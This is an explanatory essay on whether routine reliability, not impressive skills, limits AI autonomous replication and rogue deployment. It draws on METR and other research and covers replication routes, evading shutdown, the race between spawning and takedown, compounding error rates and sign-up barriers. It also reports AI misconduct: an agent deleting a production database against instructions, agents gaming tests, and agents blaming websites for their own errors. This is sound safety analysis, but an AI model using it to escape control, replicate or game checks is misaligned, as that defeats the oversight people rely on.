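# Everyday reliability of AI agents as the limit on autonomous replication and resource acquisition

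## What would an AI need to do to live and spread without human help?

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to keep itself running and copy itself without human help. The system would have to pay its own bills, recover from crashes and open its own accounts. AI companies and outside testers have watched for this ability since 2023. A system that had it might be hard to switch off, and it is hard to predict what thousands of copies could do if they ran for years.

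It is less clear what limits an AI's ability to live and spread without human help. The limit may be skills that people admire, such as finding flaws in software or making scientific discoveries. Or it may be reliability at routine tasks, such as filling in forms, watching an account balance and noticing that a server has gone down, which an AI would have to do thousands of times and nearly always correctly. AI systems are already good at much of the first kind of work, so anyone deciding what to test, and when to worry, needs to know which kind is the limit.

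### Agents, harnesses and weights

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act on a computer and see the results. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, break the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome, after which the agent goes round again. The software around the model is the harness. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. (Reid and colleagues keep a separate word, scaffold, for the tools and memory, but "harness" often covers both.)

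The model itself is a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it. Some developers keep the weights of their best models private and rent out access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run.

### The 2023 definition

The idea in its current form comes from the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. The team later became METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. On METR's own list of its research, an update on the team's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude carries the date 17 March 2023. A full report followed that year, from Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They used the name autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA, for a cluster of four abilities:

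- making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- using money or other resources to get more computing power;
- installing its own weights and harness on new machines, and improving itself;
- recognising that a strategy is failing and switching to another.

So the definition included error recovery from the start, that is, noticing that a step went wrong and fixing it before it ruins the task. Kinniment and colleagues left out escape because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if somebody leaked or stole the weights, in which case the agent wouldn't need to break out.

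The team worried about scale. A population of agents outside human control could spend its income on more copies, and even crude crimes such as blackmail do serious damage when enough copies commit them. Its announcement, *ARC Evals new report*, described agents that keep acquiring resources and improving themselves with no clear upper limit.

The agents of 2023 managed only the easiest of the twelve test tasks. They often failed to open accounts with web services, so for most tasks the researchers gave them working credentials to see how they did on the other steps. That was sensible, but it tested the stages separately. End-to-end success is harder because an agent must complete every stage in one unbroken run, and it can pass each stage in a separate test without ever doing so.

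The large developers soon had their own versions. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) traces Anthropic's discussion of model agency to ARA and lists OpenAI's "model autonomy" and Google DeepMind's "self-proliferation" alongside it. These categories have different boundaries, but all count self-replication as a core ability.

### METR's stages of rogue replication

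In November 2024 METR published a fuller account, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. The post describes rogue replication, in which AI agents outside human control acquire computing power, multiply and evade shutdown, from a model's release or escape to the resulting harm. METR concluded that there is no decisive barrier to rogue replication.

A model can get loose without doing anything difficult itself. Its developer may publish the weights, which is why the 2024 post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* treats open release as a severe threat and calls for a nonproliferation treaty. People may also launch a replicator deliberately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes that case from an agent replicating on its own initiative, which it finds would face additional barriers.

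AI agents have now escaped in a limited sense. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that it had found an AI agent acting on its own within its systems and had stopped it from going further. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* identifies the models as OpenAI's and lists the case as documented evidence of loss of control. The case is evidence that an agent can get into a system, but it is weak evidence about whether one could stay there for months, because Hugging Face contained it.

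Next the agent needs machines, and unless it takes them over, it needs money and an account. Banks and cloud providers run "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which require new customers to prove their identity, and an AI system has no identity to prove. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, includes passing identity checks in a short list of remaining gaps, along with setting up copies that keep running and getting past realistic security.

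Growth depends on a race. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes agents that treat any one machine as disposable and persist as a lineage of copies. Its condition for persistence is

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown),

where the left side is the rate at which copies start and the right side is the rate at which people remove them. Suppose each copy starts one new copy a month on average. If defenders take three weeks on average to find and remove a copy, the lineage dies out. If they take six weeks, it grows. How good the agent must be therefore depends partly on how hard people are trying to stop it, and a population that nobody bothers to remove could be fairly incompetent and still persist.

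To evade shutdown, an AI would have to withstand several parties at once. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post from early 2026, lists them: the host can switch off the server, the company that runs the model can refuse its requests, payment firms can cut off its money, and security researchers can exploit flaws in its harness. The post estimates that evading shutdown could be anywhere from simple to very difficult, depending on the set-up. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds extensive work on preventing loss of control but very little on how to respond once an AI system is already operating outside human control.

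Estimates of the harm vary even more. *Personality Self-Replicators* compares the likely damage to that of computer viruses, which cause real and continuing harm through scams, spam and wasted computing but don't endanger civilisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats autonomous replication as an existential risk, since copies that evade detection and earn money would outcompete those that don't, and people might never regain control. Much of this gap arises because the two works describe different kinds of replicators.

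"No decisive barrier" means only that a competent enough agent could get through every stage, and it leaves open how competent that is. METR gave a partial answer a year later, in its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged that agents on the current trend were unlikely, over the following six months, to acquire, maintain and defend the resources needed for rogue replication. METR named no missing area of expertise, but said that agents working against fraud teams and police would need "significant robustness and reliability at much more complex operations".

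### What gets copied

People use "self-replication" for at least three different things, and the skills involved are not the same.

A weight-copying replicator spreads by copying the whole model to other machines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication in this sense, as an agent deploying a complete working replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. Such a replicator doesn't depend on any AI company, but it has to move a very large file. *Personality Self-Replicators* puts a model with 500 billion parameters at about one terabyte. Uploading that much takes more than nine days over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, but less than a quarter of an hour between data centres at a thousand times the speed. At that speed, finding and paying for hardware that can run the model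 is a bigger problem than moving the file. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that the cost of storing and running a current model would make its covert spread easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this.

A model-renting replicator copies only its harness settings and memory, and pays a company for access to a model. The example in *Personality Self-Replicators* is OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became very popular in early 2026. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes of text, so they are trivial to copy. However, the agent must keep paying for the model, and the model company can cut it off, at least until the agent switches to another model. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that this kind of replicator will appear sooner than the kind that copies model weights, and will do less damage.

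A rogue deployment, as METR uses the term, is a set of agents that run autonomously inside an AI company without human knowledge or permission. They use the company's own machines and weights, so they don't need to earn money, pass an identity check or move a large file. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR concluded that agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

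AI agents' difficulty with accounts and payments therefore protects mainly against replicators that have to operate in the outside economy, and offers little protection against a rogue deployment.

### Sorting the steps

*Personality Self-Replicators* gives a harmless example of how copying might work. Alice tells her OpenClaw agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to a cloud host. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account to create a server, copies its files there and starts a second instance.

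The example looks easy because Alice already has an account, a means of payment and an identity, which are awkward to get. Without her, an AI would have to get them itself.

| Step | What it takes | Kind of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Open an account with a host | Forms, confirmation messages, an identity check | Mundane |
| Copy the files and start the new instance | Routine commands | Mundane |
| Earn money | Saleable work such as programming, but also finding customers, delivering and collecting payment | Both |
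| Pay the host and the model company | Watching balances and due dates | Mundane |
| Stay running for months | Noticing crashes and expired passwords, and repairing the damage | Mundane |
| Take over machines instead of renting them | Finding software flaws | Prestigious |
| Outlast people who want it gone | Judging what investigators can see and will do next | Neither |

Prestigious skills are those people admire as signs of expertise, such as finding software flaws or solving olympiad problems. Mundane reliability means doing ordinary steps correctly, noticing and fixing errors, and staying on task over a long run. How much people admire a skill doesn't show how hard it is for a machine. Copying a model's files is mundane, and agents can already do it. Keeping a service running is also mundane, but METR lists setting up a language model to keep working through hardware failures among tasks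 that would take an expert software engineer more than 20 hours.

Agents may develop impressive technical skills early. Reid and colleagues point out that programming suits AI training unusually well because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. In 2026, METR similarly found that where progress was easy to verify, as in vulnerability discovery, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. An agent that misreads a customer's email has no comparably easy way to discover the mistake. METR's 2025 evaluation describes earlier agents that solved hard, hour-long coding tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

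A single task can require both kinds of skill. Hacking is among the most prestigious of these skills, but the reported failures of agents in long cyberattacks were mostly mundane. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* summarises the failures listed in the International AI Safety Report 2026: agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and could not recover from simple errors without a person.

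METR found agents in 2026 significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries, the skills in the bottom row of the table. These skills fit neither label. People admire them, but they aren't clerical, and they aren't the sort of expertise that benchmarks usually measure. If agents acquire them last, both simple answers are wrong.

Comparing the two kinds of skill is hard partly because test scores often reward a single success. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. Pass@k, a common score, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time, independently on each try, has a pass@10 of 99.9% but only about a 0.1% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. A high pass@10 is enough for someone looking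 for one software flaw, but an agent that must pay ten bills in a row has to succeed every time.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes for 50% success and only about 30 minutes for 80%. Newer agents do far better, but the gap shows how much the time horizon can shrink when an agent must succeed more consistently.

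### The latest date and the earliest route

A gating skill is the needed ability that arrives last and so sets the date at which a threat becomes possible. Take one route to replication that needs n skills, all of them, and let tᵢ be the date when agents first have skill i at the level the route demands. Then

T(route) = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ).

If there are several routes, any one of them is enough, so the threat arrives with the earliest:

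T(threat) = min(T(route A), T(route B), …).

An example with invented dates illustrates this. On route A, the agent supports itself. It can copy files in 2025, sell programming work in 2026, open accounts in 2028 and maintain itself for months in 2030, so the route opens in 2030. On route B, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and money and checks in occasionally. The agent only needs to copy files, which it can do in 2025, and maintain itself unattended for a few weeks, which it can do in 2027. The threat therefore arrives in 2027, and the ability to maintain itself determines that date. The date would be the same if agents had learned to sell programming work three years earlier. If someone found a third route that required only a few days of self-maintenance, the threat could arrive earlier even though no agent had improved.

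A skill is the bottleneck only if the threat would have come sooner had agents gained that skill alone sooner. Showing that agents are bad at a necessary skill doesn't prove that it's the bottleneck, since they may be bad at several necessary skills at once.

The rule is a simplification. The level a skill must reach depends on the defenders, as the race between copying and takedown showed, so the arrival date can move later when banks or hosts tighten their checks. Skills also do not improve independently, and one new model may bring five of them at once. Finally, the rule gives only the date when an AI could live and spread without human help. For that to happen, somebody must still release the model or it must escape, and it must then act.

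### Three claims about mundane reliability

"Reliability is the bottleneck" can mean three things, which need different evidence.

The necessity claim is that every route to rogue replication requires everyday reliability, so one route that works without it would refute the claim. The obvious candidates are routes where people do the routine work and routes where so many copies run that replication continues even if most fail. It also matters how much reliability is necessary, because hardly anyone would deny that an agent needs some.

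The stronger, last-arrival claim is that mundane reliability will be the last skill agents acquire among those needed for the earliest route. A skill can be necessary without being last. Most of these scenarios require passable English, for example, which language models could write before the term ARA existed. When an agent fails at a sign-up form, that shows it lacks one necessary skill, but not that it has all the others. A better test is to do the mundane parts for the agent, as the ARC team did by providing ready-made accounts, and see whether it can complete the rest. Success would support the last-arrival claim. If the agent then gets stuck on hiding from investigators, another skill may be last.

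The forecasting claim, which is partly independent of the other two claims, is that people who track mundane reliability predict the threat better than people who track prestigious skills. Reliability might be the best gauge even if it isn't the last skill to arrive, as long as it rises in step with whichever skill is. It might also arrive last and be a poor gauge, because a month of bookkeeping is slower and more expensive to test than a set of olympiad problems. If reliability always trailed the prestigious skills by, say, two years, a forecaster could do just as well by tracking olympiad scores and adding two years.

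## Why do agents fail at long runs of easy steps?

Long runs of easy steps are hard because small error rates multiply. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any one error ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability

P(success) = pⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but through 500 steps only 0.7% of the time, even if the last step is no harder than the first.

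Real agents repair some of their mistakes. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the chance that a step leaves an unrepaired error is (1 − p)(1 − r), so

P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ.

With r = 0.9, the same agent still makes as many mistakes as before, but it completes 500 steps about 61% of the time. Catching nine in ten errors raises the completion rate as much as making a tenth as many errors would.

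| Unrepaired errors | 100 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 steps | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 steps | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 steps | 99% | 95% | 61% |

People also depend on recovering from their mistakes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) mentions research that found people fail at trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 times. At 1 in 200, a bookkeeper who never corrected anything would get through 500 entries without a mistake about 8% of the time. Bookkeepers do better because they reconcile their accounts, and because colleagues and customers complain when something is wrong. An agent outside human control has no colleagues, though error messages and payment reminders would alert it to some of its mistakes.

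The share r depends on two abilities, since an agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. If it notices 95% of its errors and fixes 95% of those, r is about 0.9. If it notices only half, r can't rise above 0.5, however good the agent is at repairs.

### Errors that cannot be undone

Some errors leave nothing to repair. An agent can retry a web request that timed out, but it may have no way back from a lost key, a banned account or deleted files. If a share f of errors is fatal in this sense, and the agent repairs a share r of the others, then

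P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(f + (1 − f)(1 − r)))ⁿ.

If one in twenty of the 99% agent's errors is fatal, its chance of completing 500 steps with r = 0.9 drops from 61% to 48%. Even if it repaired every non-fatal error, it would complete 500 steps only 78% of the time and 5,000 steps 8% of the time. To do better than that, it would have to make fewer fatal errors, for example by keeping backups or checking twice before it deletes anything.

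The number of dangerous steps can matter far more than the length of the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions changed anything in the outside world. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. If all 98 actions had to be right the first time, an agent that gets each action right 99% of the time would succeed in about 37% of runs. If only those two had to be right the first time and it could redo the rest, it would succeed in 98%. According to the same study, retries can turn a twenty-operation task into one of eighty, so a long log sometimes reflects repeated failures rather than an ability to handle long tasks.

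*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, finds that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and argues that testers should measure recoverability separately for systems that act on the outside world. In one well-known catastrophic case, the coding company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. An average success rate would count that failure the same as a badly formatted answer.

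### Models that copy their own mistakes

The formulas assume that an agent is as accurate late in a run as at the start. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with a simple task that required only execution, with no planning or outside knowledge. Each model was given a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

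The team first tested open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation record with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. When the record was free of errors, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting level, which suggests that the length of the text is one cause. Accuracy dropped further as the share of errors grew. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. A model that has learned to continue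 text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy over a long, error-free record, but still got worse when the record contained errors.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to think before answering, which were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. For models that did not reason, deleting earlier turns helped, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. So a harness can prevent some of these errors by controlling which earlier turns the model sees.

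The team also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's score would mean about one mistake in 9,800 steps, and Claude's about one in 1,900. Sinha and colleagues use the compounding formula to explain why such gaps open up. The number of steps an agent completes with probability s is

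H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At the same odds, 99.5% accuracy allows 138 steps and 99.9% allows 693. These agents would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps, so progress would seem to level off there while the length of task the agents could complete kept doubling.

A sensible agent would write a short program to keep a running total instead of doing the sums itself, and the program wouldn't get one step in a hundred wrong. A replicator could likewise schedule a monthly payment once instead of deciding to pay every month. Sinha and colleagues accept that tools can take over much of the execution, but note that some steps are too fuzzy to program and that calling the right tool is itself a step. So n in the formulas should count only the steps that the model carries out itself. Good automation reduces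 n, which helps as much as a higher p.

### How METR measures time horizons

Steps are hard to count outside such artificial tasks because there is no agreed definition of a step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on the time horizon, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Its 170 tasks consist of 66 single actions of 1 to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks of a minute to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. Most of the task lengths come from more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and researchers estimated the rest.

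Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon follows from the same fit, as h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same pace but was four to six times shorter.

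To see what had improved, Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from late 2023 and 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. The number of runs that failed because the agent repeated an action that didn't work fell from 12 with GPT-4 to 2 with o1, while the number that failed because it gave up too early rose from 8 to 16. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks, so the counts aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that much of the longer horizon came from better error recovery. Agents still struggled in what the researchers called messier settings, where feedback was unclear or they had to look for information.

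A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time and a third never. Its results varied only on the remaining third, so retrying helps only with those tasks.

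### The half-life of an agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves. Perhaps an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate would then decay like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀, the 50% horizon, acts as a half-life. This is the compounding formula again, with minutes in place of steps. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

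The formula also gives the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about 1/69. Each further nine, as in going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, agents will succeed at tasks of a given length 99% of the time about four years after they first succeed half the time. Progress has since been faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months, which would shorten the wait to about two years.

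Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, each of which the agent must pass, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their success would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. People may have been better at correcting their mistakes, although Ord noted that pooling people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

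### Is the failure rate constant?

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

P(success) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k).

When k = 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls with time, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Larger models failed less overall, but their k was no lower. In February, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant rate.

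The choice of curve matters little around the 50% mark. Hamilton's fit beat METR's for seven models and lost for seven. At high success rates the curves come apart, as the case of an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours illustrates:

| Required success | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, 80% horizon one fifth of the 50% one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
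| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | under 1 second | 12 seconds |

Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

In November 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that horizon curves can't reveal whether the failure rate falls during a task, because the short and long tasks in METR's suite are different tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks are forgiving, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are treacherous, with a half-life of one hour. The failure rate is constant within every task. Average success is 72% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate that gave 72% at one hour would give only 4% at ten. Someone who saw only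 the averages would wrongly conclude that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The average is higher than 4% because agents still often succeed on the forgiving ten-hour tasks, while they fail almost all the treacherous ones.

In tests by Zhao, two models made more mistakes on the same easy steps when those steps were part of a longer task. The tasks were chains of simple arithmetic, and each shorter chain was exactly the first half of a longer one. In a pilot, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each of two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. With gpt-oss-20b and chains of 48 and 96 steps, accuracy on the shared steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer chains.

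Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest share of the increase in errors on both models, though on the first they added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models read). When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a new task, with the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of a short task. That is encouraging for people who build harnesses, but a person or program has to verify the intermediate value. The evidence shows that long tasks can make easy steps harder, but it comes from two fairly small models doing arithmetic, so it doesn't establish how often this happens to leading agents doing real work.

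*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on generated tasks of varying length, over 10,664 runs. Geometric decay, the pⁿ of the compounding formula, best described the results in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length and then dropping sharply. In those cases, an agent could pass every test at the usual length and fail on slightly longer tasks.

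On current evidence, pⁿ is a fair first approximation, but nobody knows whether leading agents become more or less likely to fail as a real task goes on. Extrapolating from a 50% horizon to the 99% or 99.9% reliability that unattended work might need is guesswork.

### Consistency and average accuracy

One can also measure reliability directly by running the same task several times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. They did each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made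 tools fail with 20% probability.

The team's measure of consistency is the average over tasks of

(2q − 1)²,

where q is the share of runs at a task that succeed. A task that an agent always solves scores 1, and so does a task it never solves. A coin flip scores 0. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36, so the measure punishes occasional failure heavily. It also means that a hopeless agent can be perfectly consistent, which is why nobody should read the score without the accuracy beside it.

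Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose quickly but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Consistency remained low for all models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one.

The other measurements help show which errors agents recover from. Most models coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error, but many did worse when the instructions were rephrased. Agents had become better at stating how confident they should be on average. On τ-bench they had generally also become better at telling which of their own answers were wrong, but on GAIA they had not noticeably improved at this. So today's agents seem to recover well from errors that are reported to them and less well from their own mistakes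 that nothing flags. Recent models broke the rules less often, but the most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a weakness in an agent that has to fund itself.

These results are compatible with those of Kwa and colleagues, who credit greater reliability for much of the growth in time horizons. The two groups measure different things. As horizons lengthen, agents succeed more often at any given task, which directly benefits a replicator whose upkeep stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues set accuracy aside and measure how predictable an agent is at its present level, which matters most to someone deciding whether to leave an agent unattended. Their evidence is also narrower, covering two benchmarks with one harness each.

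### Horizons in late 2026

METR's suite ran out of hard tasks during 2026. Most of the tasks used to measure the original horizons took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded suite "nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports the underlying results. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least sometimes and four reliably.

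Because so few hard tasks are left, small choices about the data change the measured horizon a lot. METR found that Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The model's occasional failures on these short tasks had flattened the curve of success rate against task length. So even one of the best models of early 2026 still sometimes failed at tasks that take a person a few minutes.

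In May METR added a warning that its task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it scored cheating, meaning runs in which the agent gamed the test instead of doing the task. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The lower figure is the better guide to self-maintenance, because an agent whose server fails has to actually restore it.

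Other evidence suggests that agents can do much longer work than the old suite could measure. METR found that agents completed tasks that would take people weeks on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which they rebuild a complex program without seeing its source code. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents new METR measurements. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Agents remained weaker at work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

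The same proportional increase in time horizon also represents a larger gain at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

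### Many short jobs

The work an agent must do to keep itself running is mostly different from the work that long time horizons measure, though some evaluators treat them as a sign of danger. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and reserves long time horizons for work whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a complicated system. Keeping a server paid for and running is closer to the maths problems, because it consists of short jobs that recur.

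Suppose the upkeep would take a person ten minutes a day, or about 61 hours a year, and the agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. If its failure rate is constant and every failure is fatal, it has about a 3% chance of surviving the year. If its failure rate instead falls during each task, with k = 0.6, the agent fails more often, because each day's job starts again at the stage where failure is most likely. It fails at about 5% of the daily jobs, or 19 a year, so if every failure were fatal it would almost certainly not survive the year.

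However, most missed jobs are not fatal, since the agent can often do the work the next day. If one failure in ten were fatal, the agent in the second case would survive the year about 15% of the time, and if one in a hundred were, about 83%. These figures are for a single copy, and a large population could withstand more losses. The failure rate also comes from software tests, and an agent may be much better or worse at upkeep than at programming. But the figures show how much survival depends on whether others give the agent a chance to correct its mistakes. A host that sends three reminders before it deletes an unpaid server allows far more errors than one that closes the account at the first failed payment.

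## Why are accounts, logins and payments hard for AI agents?

A person can rent a server in a few minutes by choosing a plan, filling in a form, confirming an email address and paying. Agents have trouble with this for three reasons, which people often confuse. Some agents are bad at operating a screen, so they click the wrong button or miss an error message. Many websites put up barriers to keep programs out. And some steps require a legal identity, a bank account or a phone, which an AI system doesn't have, however skilled it is.

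Better models will learn to control a screen. They will probably also solve more of today's verification puzzles, but website owners can respond with harder ones. Improving a model doesn't give it a legal identity, such as a passport, so if that is what holds a replicator up, the last obstacle isn't a skill of any kind.

Much of the evidence on how agents handle everyday computer work comes from the AI Village. AI Digest, a research project that tracks AI abilities, started the Village in April 2025. The organisers gave agents from several companies their own computers, Google accounts and internet access, and set them goals such as raising money for charity. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* counts 16 goals and 19 models by the end of that year. A language model wrote the summaries in AI Digest's public log, so some of their details may be wrong.

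### Renting a server, step by step

Opening an account usually starts with a form, and a person filling it in notices when a box turns red. AI agents can miss their own mistakes. In summer 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product in its online shop because it kept misclicking. It recorded the misclicks in its memory as website faults, which led it to treat the next one as a fault too. Other agents also blamed websites for their mistakes. During a week of debates in September, they became preoccupied with documenting bugs, and 48% of the bugs they reported proved impossible to reproduce. An agent that blames the website fails at the first stage of error recovery, noticing its own mistake, and so won't correct it.

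Next, the host sends a code to the customer's email address and often another to a phone. The Village agents could read email because the organisers had given them accounts. They had no phones, but OpenAI's o3 sometimes acted as if it had one. An agent that makes this mistake during a sign-up may wait for a code that will never arrive.

Many hosts then show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, such as picking out every picture with a bicycle. Most people solve it in seconds. When the Village agents tried to recruit people for an experiment in September 2025, CAPTCHAs and platform errors hindered them, and they collected only 39 of the 126 responses they needed.

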